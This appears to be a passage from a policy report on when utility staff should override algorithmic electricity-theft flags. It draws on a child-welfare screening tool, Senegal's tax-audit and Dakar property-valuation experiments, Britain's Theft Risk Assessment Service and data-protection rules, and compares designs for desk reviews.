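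The county later discovered that the tool had been calculating some scores from wrong data. Some database queries had returned zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some errors were large enough to change whether a worker needed approval to close the case.

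Child welfare workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override it. They also had the family's records and the caller's account. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, access to the correct information in the county's systems helped workers make better decisions, and they used their own experience to send some low-scoring cases for investigation.

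The result doesn't prove that workers noticed the errors. Suppose a worker ignores the score and her own judgment agrees with the correct recommendation in 80% of cases. If a fault reverses the recommendation, she will agree with the wrong one in only 20%. She will seem good at spotting faulty scores although she never looked at them. De-Arteaga and colleagues have a partial answer. Workers' decisions changed markedly after the tool arrived, so they weren't all ignoring it. But the comparison doesn't show how many errors workers recognised and how many they avoided by relying on what they already knew.

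Either way, the workers prevented some of the damage that a fully automatic system would have done, because they had a second source of information. If they had seen only the score, or a summary made from the same faulty queries, they would have been much less likely to catch a mistake. A theft reviewer likewise needs the original meter readings and work orders to catch errors such as the missing readings after a meter replacement.

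The study provides little evidence on how often workers should overrule a score that comes from correct data, because it measures whether they followed the tool. The county never expected them to follow it every time. A worker might accept that a family is at high risk but decide against an investigation because a colleague completed one last week. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore warn against treating agreement with the score as a measure of trust in it.

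The tool's target, whether a child goes into care, is also a weaker standard than a technician's finding in a theft case, because it depends partly on the agency's own decisions. A bypass around a meter exists whether or not the company looks for it. The hotline workers also had better information than most desk reviewers, since they could draw on a new account of what was happening in the home. A theft reviewer usually has only records that may be months old. Nor did the hotline workers have to weigh travel the way a utility with a fixed number of crew hours does.

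### Results from other tasks

The poor record of the inspectors and most of the judges fits a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses occurred in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were better in tasks that involved creating content. Combining the two improved the result when people were better than the AI on their own, and made it worse when the AI was better.

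A utility can't apply this finding until it knows whether its reviewers or its model are better at choosing customers, and selective labels make that hard to learn. An average across many tasks is also weak evidence about a reviewer who knows a fact the model lacks. The hotline workers had such a fact whenever the tool had lost a family's history, even if its scores were more accurate than their judgment in most other cases.

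People can also know things about the work that an algorithm leaves out. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where some analysts received their cases from managers and others from an algorithm. Using the algorithm reduced the share of cases completed on time by five percentage points. The experiment compared ways of assigning work and measured punctuality, so it did not test whether people should overrule predictions or how accurate those predictions were. Still, it suggests that a utility could be worse off letting software assign its crews, even if the software predicts theft better than its staff do.

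## Senegal: one experiment for the inspectors, one for the algorithm

Senegal's tax administration has compared algorithms with its officials in two large experiments, with opposite results. In the first, inspectors and a risk score each selected firms to audit, and the inspectors' selections did better. In the second, officials and a formula each estimated the rental value of properties in Dakar, and the formula was far more accurate. Because the same administration took part in both within a few years, the contrast can help an electricity company decide when to rely on its staff and when to rely on a model.

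### A risk score for tax audits

Until 2018, Senegalese tax inspectors chose all the firms they audited. They had rules of thumb, such as avoiding firms with low turnover, but no formula. A team of economists then began using a score to choose about half of the audits, as *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes.

The score compared each firm's tax returns with what customs, government purchasers and trading partners had reported about it. A firm's score rose if, for example, it declared sales of 250 million CFA francs while others reported buying 400 million francs' worth from it (invented figures). It also rose if the firm looked unusual among firms of similar size in its sector, perhaps because its profits were low. The team ranked comparable firms and selected those with the highest scores. They didn't use machine learning because they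 wanted inspectors to understand the formula and had few past audit results to train a model on.

An electricity company could build a similar score by comparing the energy that passes through a transformer with the total on the meters it supplies, and each bakery's consumption with that of other bakeries.

The experiment covered two kinds of audit. In a full audit, a team of inspectors visits the firm and may request information for up to a year. Inspectors chose half of the full audits, and the other half were selected by the score. In a desk audit, one inspector checks the firm's returns from the office. Each inspector chose 45% of her desk audits, another 45% were selected by the score, and the rest were drawn at random. The random share was larger at first. In *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2018) registered 798 desk audits, a quarter of them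 random, and 317 full audits.

Inspectors submitted their choices before they knew the algorithm's, so the experiment compares two lists and doesn't measure overrides of individual flags. Inspectors chose only about one in ten of the firms that the algorithm picked. According to slides by EDI (2018), the research programme that supported the study, the average risk score in the desk audits was 95 for the algorithm's choices, 33 for the inspectors' and 25 for firms drawn at random. Either the inspectors were looking at something the algorithm missed, or they were choosing only slightly better than chance.

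For desk audits, the researchers also randomly varied what they told inspectors about a firm, however the firm had been selected. Some inspectors received nothing extra, some received the three main warning signs, and some received both the warning signs and a spreadsheet with four years of the firm's data. In the 2022 analysis, the information made inspectors more likely to start an audit but did not significantly increase what they found. Similarly, telling a crew why the model flagged a customer might persuade them to visit without making them better at finding a hidden bypass.

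### Why the published figures changed

The size of the inspectors' advantage depends on the version of the study. In 2022, Bachas and colleagues reported a small gap in the audits that inspectors started and no significant difference in the payments they demanded. Brockmeyer's 2024 abstract for *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* still described the amounts as similar. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, September 2025) reported much larger gaps, which the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) revised.

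| Version | Gap in audits started or carried out | Evasion detected by the algorithm's audits |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 paper | 4 percentage points | No significant difference |
| 2024 abstract | Inspectors' choices ahead, no figure | Similar |
| September 2025 paper | 18 percentage points | 89% less |
| Early 2026 replication record | 17 percentage points | 47% less |

The rise from 4 to 18 points is likely due to a difference in which audits are counted. The 2022 figure averages full and desk audits, while the International Growth Centre (IGC) attributes the 18 points to full audits alone. Inspectors were already more reluctant to start the algorithm's full audits.

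The change from similar amounts to 89% less is harder to trace, partly because the early results were unclear. The abstract of the 2022 paper reports higher fines for the inspectors in absolute terms, but its introduction calls the amounts statistically equivalent. "Statistically equivalent" may only mean that the data were too noisy to reveal a difference, which is plausible because a few large firms can account for much of the money.

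Skipped audits may also have contributed. If the early comparison covered only audits that inspectors had started, and the later one counted skipped audits as zero, the algorithm's total would fall. But skipped audits alone could produce an 89% shortfall only if inspectors had carried out about 20% of the audits they chose themselves (18 ÷ 0.89). For the revised figures, the same calculation gives 36%.

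The fall from 89% to 47% came while World Bank staff were checking the paper's code. Neither Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues' *README* (2025), a guide to that code, nor the checkers' report, Reyes Retana and Smith's *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (2026), gives a reason. The cause may be the way the researchers turned amounts into percentages. Many audits find nothing, and zero has no logarithm. The measures they registered in 2018 include a common substitute, the inverse hyperbolic sine:

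arcsinh(Y) = ln(Y + √(Y² + 1))

With this substitute, the estimated percentage gap depends on the unit of money. As an invented example, suppose every completed audit finds 10 million francs, and inspectors complete 60% of their own choices and 42% of the algorithm's. The algorithm's choices then bring in 30% less on average. Converting the difference in average arcsinh into a percentage gives a shortfall of 95% if amounts are in francs and 42% if they are in millions of francs. A change of unit could explain a revision as large as the one from 89% to 47%, but this is a guess.

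Every version of Bachas and colleagues' paper reports that inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits than of their own, and none reports that the algorithm detected more evasion overall. For the amount, 47% is the better figure to quote. Reyes Retana and Smith reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper from the researchers' data, which confirms the calculations but not the choice of method. The paper's listing at the Centre for Economic Policy Research still gives 18 points and 89%.

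### Better choices or less effort

The inspectors may have chosen firms with more evasion to find. They may also have worked less hard on firms they had not chosen, which would produce much the same results.

Suppose an electricity company gives its crews 100 customers chosen by experts and 100 chosen by a model, and 30 customers in each group have NTL. The crews visit 90 of the experts' customers and detect 90% of the NTL among them. They visit only 70 of the model's customers and, because they expect to find nothing, detect only 70% of the NTL among those. The company records about 24 cases from the experts' list and 15 from the model's, with hit rates of 27% and 21%. A manager would probably conclude that the experts choose better, although the two lists are equally good.

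The evidence suggests that inspectors' effort was part of the problem in Senegal. The researchers could not change inspectors' pay, and Bachas and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors could put more work into their own cases, even though their superiors pressed them to treat all cases alike. According to Brockmeyer, the algorithm's audits took less time and fewer staff, and observable differences between the firms do not explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the audits it selected. But those audits may have been shorter partly because the firms were smaller. The firms inspectors chose reported 50–80% more revenue on average than the algorithm's, and larger firms usually take longer to audit.

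Other evidence suggests that the inspectors did choose better, at least where data were scarce. In the 2022 analysis, the algorithm's audits were less likely than the inspectors' to uncover evasion among firms without third-party data, such as customs records, but more likely among firms with such data. Only about 28% of taxpayers had it. If inspectors had simply neglected every case they hadn't chosen, the algorithm should have done worse in both groups. This doesn't settle the matter, because customs records may make evasion so obvious that even a half-hearted audit finds it.

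A mismatch between cases and staff could also have contributed. Inspectors could choose desk audits that suited their experience, but the researchers assigned the algorithm's desk audits at random among the inspectors in each office, so an inspector who knew the fishing trade might have received a construction company. Ferreira, who also worked on the Senegalese study, and Cermeño León trace the fall in punctuality in the Peruvian experiment to this kind of mismatch, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts and the algorithm did not.

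The random desk audits allow a fairer test of the score, because inspectors chose neither the random firms nor the algorithm's. Comparing the two groups can show whether the score works better than random selection, but not whether it works better than the inspectors' judgment. Testing that would require inspectors to audit firms without knowing how each firm was selected. Utilities can arrange this more easily than tax offices, since their technicians already work from lists that someone else made.

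IGC calls implementation the main bottleneck in Senegal, while the researchers consider their results consistent with the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the published results don't show how much of the gap each accounts for. Neglect should also worry a utility because a careless report of no NTL distorts the data used to train the next model.

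### A better algorithm, and corruption

The researchers later tested a more sophisticated algorithm, a random forest, which is the method Boston used for restaurants. They concluded that it would have raised detected evasion only moderately. That weakens the objection that the inspectors did better because the original algorithm was too simple. But the random forest was trained only on what inspectors had found, so if they neglected the cases the original algorithm chose, those firms would have looked more honest in the data than they were.

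Machine learning appears more promising in Italy. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used the tax returns and audits of the country's sole proprietors. They calculated that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with as many chosen by their algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%, and the evaded tax paid back by 29%. Italy's rich data may explain much of the difference from Senegal. Another reason may be that the Italian study relied on past audits, so no inspector had to carry out an audit that the algorithm had chosen.

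Accurate predictions can also fail to bring in money. IGC describes an Indian state where inspections guided by machine learning identified ghost firms, companies that exist only on paper, without necessarily leading to more enforcement. The models had learned from signs that only roughly matched what the law could punish. A theft model has the same weakness if it learns to find unusual consumption that the utility cannot bill for.

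The algorithm did not reduce corruption in Senegal. The researchers registered a plan to measure corruption by asking taxpayers about bribes, gifts and attempts at collusion, and they surveyed about 750 firms in the Dakar region. Firms have good reason to keep quiet about bribes, so a survey could miss a modest change. But the result is plausible, because inspectors who could no longer choose a firm could still offer to overlook what they found there. A utility that lets a model choose which customers to inspect would still have to deal with bribes during inspections.

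### Valuing property in Dakar

In the second experiment, officials estimated the market rent of properties, on which Senegal charges an annual tax. For *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) worked with the tax administration on a census of more than 41,600 properties in 94 neighbourhoods between 2021 and 2023.

In 47 randomly chosen neighbourhoods, officials visited each property and set its value by their own judgment, as they had always done. In the other 47, they recorded each property's features on a tablet, and a formula combined those features with satellite images to predict the value. The researchers also valued these properties with a formula that used only location and built area, measured remotely.

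To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the results with certified assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties. The assessors valued these properties regardless of what the official or the formula had concluded, so the study avoids the problem of selective labels. Error is the absolute difference between the value on the tax roll and the assessor's value. Compared with the officials' judgment, the hybrid method reduced this error by 45% and the pure formula by 56%.

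Officials undervalued expensive properties most. The tax code implies that owners in the most expensive fifth should pay 8.6% of the annual rent. With the officials' values, they would pay 1.7%, less than the 3.8% in the cheapest fifth. The hybrid raised the rate for the most expensive fifth to 5.2%, and the pure formula raised it to 6.6%. Differences between individual officials explained 34% of the variation in the error.

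The hybrid fitted the assessors' values better when the researchers built it, but it did worse in practice because officials entered wrong features for the properties. A theft model that relies on meter readers' entries, such as "premises closed", could fail in the same way, even if it tested well on carefully cleaned records.

Knebelmann and colleagues then investigated why officials had undervalued the expensive properties, and concluded that the officials lacked knowledge and were not colluding with owners by recording low values as a favour, perhaps for a bribe. The researchers showed officials photographs of properties and asked them to estimate the values in a test where nobody could gain from a low answer. The officials again undervalued the expensive ones. In the field, the pattern was also similar whether or not they had met the owner, although a corrupt deal would normally require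 a meeting. Some officials could still have repeated their field habits in the test, but the two results together make collusion an unlikely main cause.

The photographs also revealed a prejudice, as officials valued the same property 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired. In the data, retirees' incomes and property values were no lower than other people's, although people in Dakar regard retirees as vulnerable. According to Knebelmann and colleagues, neither more training nor adding the officials' own valuations to the formula would have helped much.

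Officials were less likely than the formula to overvalue the cheapest properties, and their disadvantage shrank when they had met the owner or when the property was rented. The researchers therefore suggest that a government worried about overtaxing poor owners should let officials value the cheapest fifth of properties and use the formula alone for the rest.

One objection is that the assessors supplied both the values used to calibrate the formulas and the values used to test them. The researchers tested the formulas on properties left out of the calibration, and also built versions from values collected in their own surveys. These versions were less accurate but still beat the officials. Even so, the benchmark for each property is one professional's opinion, not an actual rent.

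### What could reconcile the two results

Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that the experiments differed in two ways. The tax inspectors were highly skilled, and the audit team had no measurements of true evasion to base its score on. Nobody has varied these factors across the two tasks, so the evidence for them comes from comparisons within each experiment.

The lack of correct answers to learn from is probably not the whole explanation. The property formulas learned from 4,916 assessors' valuations and the audit score learned from no audit results, but the random forest did learn from audit results and would have helped only moderately. A utility with poor records could get correct answers by carefully inspecting customers whom neither its staff nor a model had picked. A utility with good meter data needs such inspections too, because low consumption on a smart meter can mean either theft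 or an empty house.

The comparison of firms with and without third-party records also provides some evidence that the quality of the data used to score each case matters. The researchers didn't assign those records at random, and larger firms were more likely to have them, so firm size could be the real cause. If data quality is the cause, a utility that meters its transformers should let the model choose most visits, because energy that disappears between the transformer and the customers is evidence independent of any customer's meter. A utility with patchy monthly readings should let its staff choose more of the visits. Many utilities have both kinds of district and could divide their campaigns between the model and staff district by district.

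Officials' private information was tested directly in Dakar, and they had little of it except about cheap properties. In the audits, the researchers infer it from the inspectors' results. Staff don't necessarily know more where records are poor. The Dakar administration had almost no usable records of property prices, and its officials generally didn't know the prices either. Before relying on its staff's local knowledge, a utility with poor records could adapt the photograph test by giving reviewers the files of completed inspections, without the results, and asking them to predict which found NTL. Where meter data are good, reviewers should also have to predict better than the model for the same customers.

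The difference between the tasks may explain the split results, though neither experiment tested this. A property's rent depends largely on visible features such as its size and location, while a firm that evades tax tries to hide the evidence. Finding a meter bypass resembles a tax audit, but estimating how much a customer should have consumed is closer to a property valuation. A utility with good meter data could therefore let software calculate recovered energy even if experts have a say in whom to visit. If the records are poor, neither software nor experts have much to base an estimate on, and the technician's measurements at the site matter more.

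The experiments also differed in whether people had to carry out the algorithm's decision. The pure property formula produced a value without anyone's help, but inspectors had to investigate the firms selected by the audit score. The researchers measured two effects of relying on people, the 17-point gap in completed audits and the hybrid formula's losses from officials' mistakes, but not how thoroughly inspectors worked once they had started. Every theft model depends on crews in the same way, however good its data. If a crew reports no NTL at a flagged address, a company with smart meters can check whether consumption jumps after the visit, which would suggest that the customer removed a bypass the crew had missed. A company with poor records would have to send a second crew to some of those addresses.

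## Great Britain: a shared theft-risk score and duties towards the suspected customer

In Great Britain, an electricity supplier can lose money by proving that a customer stole from it. Households buy electricity from competing suppliers, who share the cost of undetected theft. A supplier that confirms a theft must enter an estimate of the stolen energy in the industry's accounts and pay the generation and network charges on it. *Tackling Electricity Theft* (2014), which sets out reforms by the energy regulator, Ofgem, calls detection a pure cost to the supplier in most cases, because thieves seldom repay enough to cover those charges.

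Suppose a supplier recovers £300 from a thief but owes £700 in charges (invented figures). In the rule p × R − c, R is then −£400, so the supplier loses money on the visit even if theft is certain.

### The Theft Risk Assessment Service

Some suppliers investigated theft anyway, but others did little, and their customers could steal with less risk. In July 2014 Ofgem added a condition to suppliers' licences, 12A, that obliges them to detect, investigate and prevent theft. In a letter, Ofgem (2014) gave them until the end of February 2016 to set up a shared Theft Risk Assessment Service (TRAS).

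The service started in April 2016 and covered both gas and electricity. According to Ofgem's *The Retail Energy Code* (2020), suppliers sent their consumption data to a contractor, which compared each property with the usual pattern for that type of home or household and passed anomalies to the customer's supplier as leads. The contractor also had wider data sets and experience of profiling people for credit scores. Large suppliers already had similar software, so the service was most useful to small ones.

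Ofgem expected suppliers to investigate every flag unless they had a good reason not to. Some suppliers objected that this would cost too much. Ofgem replied that they could assess every case at a desk and investigate only those that met certain criteria. This allowed experts to dismiss flags, but Ofgem didn't define what counted as a good reason. The experts also worked for companies that could lose money by finding theft.

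Ofgem expected the score to improve the success rate of investigations only slightly. The impact assessment published with the reforms, also titled *Tackling Electricity Theft* (2014), assumed that the service would raise the share of investigations that find theft from 60% to 62%. At those rates, finding 28,000 thefts would take about 45,200 investigations instead of 46,700. Even at £400 per investigation, this would save only about £600,000 a year, while Ofgem put the running costs of the service and the related payment schemes at £4.5 million. To justify those costs, the service had to get suppliers to investigate more, or identify thieves they would otherwise have missed.

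Ofgem's model predicted that better flags alone would not lead suppliers to investigate. The model assumed that suppliers investigate only when they gain by it. Ofgem compared the results with 2010/11, when suppliers detected 15,956 domestic thefts.

| Measures | Domestic thefts detected per year | Change in annual benefit to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| TRAS and stricter audits of reported theft | 0 | −£15.6 million |
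| The same, with suppliers sharing 80% of the charges | 0 | −£3.6 million |
| The same, plus £400 for each theft detected | 28,000 | +£35.8 million |

The invented supplier above shows why. If it shares 80% of its £700 in charges with the others, it pays about £140 and gains £160 from each theft it finds. At £120 per visit, a visit breaks even when the chance of finding theft is 75%, well above the expected 62%. A £400 payment raises the gain to £560 and lowers the break-even chance to 21%. The 28,000 in the table is less informative than it looks, because the payment fund had money for at most that many domestic thefts.

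Suppliers began receiving flags before they could claim the payments. They could claim for confirmed gas thefts from June 2017 and for confirmed electricity thefts from June 2018, so for two years they received electricity flags without any payment for acting on them.

### Why the service ended

In 2019 the accounting firm BDO concluded that the expected benefits of the service up to March 2021 did not justify continuing it in its existing form. According to Ofgem, many suppliers doubted that the number and quality of its leads, compared with those from their own methods, were worth the cost. But Ofgem also noted that the poor value might reflect suppliers' ability or willingness to use the leads, so, as with the tax audits in Senegal, the list itself may not have been the problem.

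Knowing how many flags led to an investigation, and how many of those investigations found theft, would help to separate the two explanations, but neither figure appears to be public. Ofgem's *Energy theft in Great Britain (GB)* (2023) covers only later years and gives totals that combine all kinds of leads. Suppliers confirmed 17,423 thefts in 2021/22 and 16,581 in 2022/23, about 40% of the target of 41,000 in each year. Totals can also be doubtful. A report by the Joint Office of Gas Transporters (2024) mentions concerns that two groups of gas companies, shippers and suppliers, were reporting different numbers.

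BDO judged the industry's tip-off line more favourably, finding that its benefits exceeded its costs. Members of the public report suspected theft to the charity Crimestoppers, which passes the reports to the companies. A neighbour who has seen someone run a cable around a meter has information that no consumption record contains. Nobody seems to have compared tips with flags from the same period, but BDO's finding suggests that a utility should try collecting tips before it pays for a more elaborate score.

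The contract for the service expired at the end of March 2021. Ofgem wanted a replacement by April 2022, but the Retail Energy Code Company (RECCo), the industry body responsible for it, decided to review what suppliers needed instead of immediately buying a similar service. One alternative was a national service that could have required suppliers to investigate the highest-risk cases, leaving them less freedom to dismiss flags. Late in 2021, RECCo put off the decision until the consultancy Capgemini had estimated how much energy people were stealing. RECCo reported that the estimate was up to 2,837 GWh of electricity a year.

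Under the new Referral Assessment Service, which Ofgem (2025) approved in June 2025, a supplier or network company that already suspects theft submits the case with its evidence. Staff score the case against set criteria and, if they accept it, pass it to a new Energy Theft Unit, which concentrates on organised crime and people who sell meter tampering as a service. The company can appeal a rejection. The new service may help with serious cases, but it doesn't scan all customers for suspicious consumption as the old service did, and nothing seems to have replaced that scanning.

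### Grounds to visit and grounds to accuse

A faulty meter counts as a success in the hit rate, but the supplier makes a serious mistake if it treats the customer as a thief. The customer may face a large bill, lose their electricity supply or end up in court. Condition 12A therefore requires much stronger evidence for an accusation than for a visit. The table follows Ofgem's March 2014 wording, except for the last row, which gives the ordinary standard in criminal cases.

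| Step | What the supplier needs |
|---|---|
| Investigate | No fixed minimum, but reasonable grounds to suspect theft oblige it to act |
| Charge the customer for stolen energy | Evidence that the customer more likely than not caused the theft on purpose or through culpable negligence |
| Disconnect the supply because of theft | Evidence that it more likely than not has the legal power to do so |
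| Secure a conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |

A visit can make financial sense when the probability of theft is only 20%. At that probability, the technician should expect to find an honest customer in at least four out of five visits, so neither the appointment letter nor the conversation at the door should imply that the customer is probably stealing.

Even a score above 0.50 isn't enough to charge anyone. If the model is well calibrated, about 60 of every 100 customers who score 0.60 have NTL. Suppose 15 of those 60 have faulty meters and another 10 moved into homes where a previous occupant had tampered with the meter. Then only 35 of the 100 would have stolen electricity. The score also describes customers with similar records, but a charge needs evidence of what this customer did, such as a bypass and signs of who installed it.

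Suppliers must treat customers fairly and professionally throughout. If they conclude that theft occurred, they must explain in plain language why they think so, how they calculated the charge and how to dispute it. They must also try to find out whether anyone in the home is of pensionable age, disabled or chronically sick, and whether the customer will have difficulty paying. If either is true, they must offer a prepayment meter, where safe and practicable, before seeking to disconnect the home. They must take all reasonable steps not to disconnect an elderly, disabled or chronically sick person in winter. In a 2023 letter, Ofgem reminded suppliers of their duties to gather evidence and identify vulnerable customers.

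These duties don't justify dismissing more flags. Ofgem cites an estimate by the trade body Energy UK that meter tampering causes a death every ten days in Great Britain. A visit may prevent a fire even if the supplier can't prove who tampered with the meter, and measuring only the energy recovered leaves out that benefit.

### When the law requires a person to decide

Data-protection law also regulates how a company reaches a decision about a person. It covers households and sole traders, but generally not limited companies.

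In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. These apply when a company takes a "significant decision" without meaningful human involvement. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may now take most such decisions without human review beforehand, but it must tell the person about the decision, let them contest it and give their side, and arrange for a human to intervene if they ask.

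The rules are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health, or if the company relies on the Act's new list of "recognised legitimate interests" as its legal basis for using the data. That list includes detecting and preventing crime, so a supplier with a theft model might want to rely on it, but a supplier that did so couldn't leave a significant decision to software alone. Other legal bases may be available.

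Whether human involvement is meaningful depends partly on how much the decision relies on profiling. A reviewer's involvement would probably count as meaningful if they examined the technician's photographs and could reject the charge, but it would hardly count if they approved 50 charges in ten minutes without opening a file.

The EU's GDPR is more restrictive. Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, after a lender refused a woman a loan. It ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Companies therefore can't avoid Article 22 simply by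 having one firm calculate the score and another act on it.

That reasoning could apply to a service like the TRAS if suppliers billed or disconnected people largely because of its flags. It applies less easily to visits, because a technician normally collects new evidence before the supplier does anything else, whereas a poor credit score can lead directly to a refusal. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but are not bound by it.

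Choosing whom to visit is probably not a significant decision in the ordinary case, because the customer owes nothing as a result and keeps her supply. She can also refuse entry, and the supplier would then need a warrant except in an emergency. Charging or disconnecting her is clearly a significant decision. Setting the amount of the charge is part of that decision, so a person should check any figure that software has calculated.

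A 2020 court ruling in The Hague gives the opposite view some support. The court stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that flagged people for investigation of welfare and tax fraud, on human-rights grounds. It found that a flag significantly affected a person's private life, but left open whether this met the definition in Article 22. SyRI combined far more kinds of personal data than a meter model does, and no court appears to have decided the matter for theft inspections.

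A flag would also be more serious if it led to more than a visit. In 2020 Ofgem supported in principle letting suppliers stop a customer from switching to a competitor during an active theft investigation. Ofgem reported that suppliers still had no way to do this by 2025. If they gained one, and a flag automatically opened an investigation, the flag could keep an honest household on a more expensive tariff.

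### A household that one resident has left

Suppose a couple in their seventies use about 17 kWh a day, half of it for the husband's oxygen machine (all details are invented). In March he moves to a care home and takes the machine with him. Consumption drops to about 9 kWh a day, and the house scores 0.30.

In the desk review, an expert sees that the wife asked the supplier in March to take the machine off its register of medical equipment. Suppose that, among customers with this score, such an entry is a fifth as common in NTL cases as in clean ones. The odds of NTL then fall from 3:7 to 3:35, a probability of about 8%, and the expert dismisses the flag. Before doing so, she should check that the explanation fits. A machine that draws 350 watts around the clock uses 8.4 kWh a day, which matches the drop, but it wouldn't explain a drop of 14 kWh a day or one that began in November.

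The supplier had deliberately kept health data out of the model. Here the expert's private information is facts that the company holds but has good reason not to use for scoring everyone. She also needs a lawful reason to look at them.

Suppose the wife never called. The expert finds nothing, and a visit is reasonable at a probability of 30%. The technician finds a seal missing from the meter. If missing seals are five times as common among customers with NTL, the probability rises to 68%. A careless supplier might bill the customer at this point, before anyone has asked her why her consumption fell. When asked, she shows the technician the care-home contract. If the two signs are unrelated, the contract lowers the odds by the same factor of five, and the probability returns to 30%. The supplier has no grounds to charge her. It can test the meter, replace the seal and close the case if the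 meter is accurate.

If the technician had found a bypass instead, there would be little doubt that someone had stolen electricity, but the supplier would still need evidence that she was responsible. A previous owner might have installed it, and the care-home contract wouldn't show whether one did. The date of the drop might help, because a bypass fitted years ago wouldn't explain why consumption halved in March.

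## Designing a review whose overrides can be checked

Nobody visited the 177 customers whose flags the Croatian investigators dismissed, so the company can't tell how many of them had NTL. A company can avoid this problem if it decides before a campaign what its reviewers must write down and which dismissed customers it will inspect anyway.

### Six ways to run a desk review

The table applies six designs to a hypothetical campaign with 500 flags. The reviewers would dismiss 100 of these if left to themselves. Reading a file takes 15 minutes, about as long as it took in Croatia.

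| Design | What the reviewer does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free discretion | Reads the file and the score, then decides | 125 hours |
| First judgement | Estimates the chance of NTL before seeing the score, then decides | About 125 hours |
| Coded reasons | Picks a reason from a list for each override | 125 hours, plus a minute per override |
| Cap on overrides | Dismisses no more than 50 flags | 125 hours, plus the loss from good overrides she can't make |
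| Second reviewer | Passes each proposed dismissal to a colleague, who also reads the file | 150 hours |
| Borderline scores only | Reads only the 150 files closest to the cut-off | 38 hours |

Letting reviewers override the model at their own discretion has the weakest support. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews the research and concludes that people are usually wrong about when to depart from an algorithm's advice. In one of its examples, London police trusted a facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Boston's restaurant inspectors made the opposite mistake and relied too much on their own lists. A company that records only the final decision can't tell which mistake its reviewers are making.

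Asking reviewers for a judgement before they see the model's prediction shows what they would have decided without it. Once people have seen a prediction, it is hard to separate their opinion from it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and further under time pressure.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some had to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's predictions, while others saw the predictions from the start. Those who judged first took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. Since the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, this independence was no clear advantage. Revision was more common in an experiment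 cited in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), where participants were 65% more likely to revise an answer if they had judged first. A utility should therefore ask for a first judgement mainly to measure its reviewers' own judgement, and should not expect the order alone to improve decisions.

Coded reasons are quick to record, but staff can select one without explaining the override. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 cases in which primary-care staff overrode a computer's warning that two drugs might interact, and judged 158 of the overrides inappropriate. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", which describes a plan but gives no evidence that the warning was wrong. Staff chose "other" in 98 cases and wrote an explanation in only 18 of them.

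*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), which studied cases that a language model investigated and wrote up, warns against treating a written rationale as evidence of a good decision. A theft reviewer should therefore have to name a fact, its source and its date, so that someone else can check it.

If only overrides require paperwork, a busy reviewer has a reason to approve doubtful flags. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) shows in a theoretical model that people follow recommendations too closely when departing from them has personal drawbacks. Requiring a short reason for approvals too would make approving a flag as much work as overriding it.

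A cap forces reviewers to save overrides for the cases where they matter most. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out the best way to use a fixed number. In an invented example, a reviewer has one override left and two flags to read. Half of all flags give her no reason to override, and overriding the others gains €60 on average. Saving the override for the last flag is therefore worth €30 on average, so she should use it on the first flag only if it gains more than that. If a few overrides are worth far more than the rest, she should be more patient.

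Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers departed from the usual assignments most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules could explain that pattern. Nobody has tested whether capping the number of overrides improves decisions. A cap could do harm if one database error produced 80 false flags and the reviewer could dismiss only 50, so corrections of wrong data shouldn't count towards it.

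A second reviewer can catch mistakes but may also lead the first to distrust good advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three randomised experiments in which people who always saw a second opinion relied less on AI advice, both when it was wrong and when it was correct. When they could choose whether to ask a peer, their reliance on correct advice sometimes did not fall.

Breast-cancer screening offers better evidence for using second reviewers selectively. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which used software to send high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the trial covered 105,915 women. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the group where two radiologists read every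 scan, and the reading workload was 44% lower. The radiologists also saw the software's advice, which may explain part of the gain. A utility could similarly require a second opinion only when a reviewer wants to dismiss a flag with a high score or a large potential recovery.

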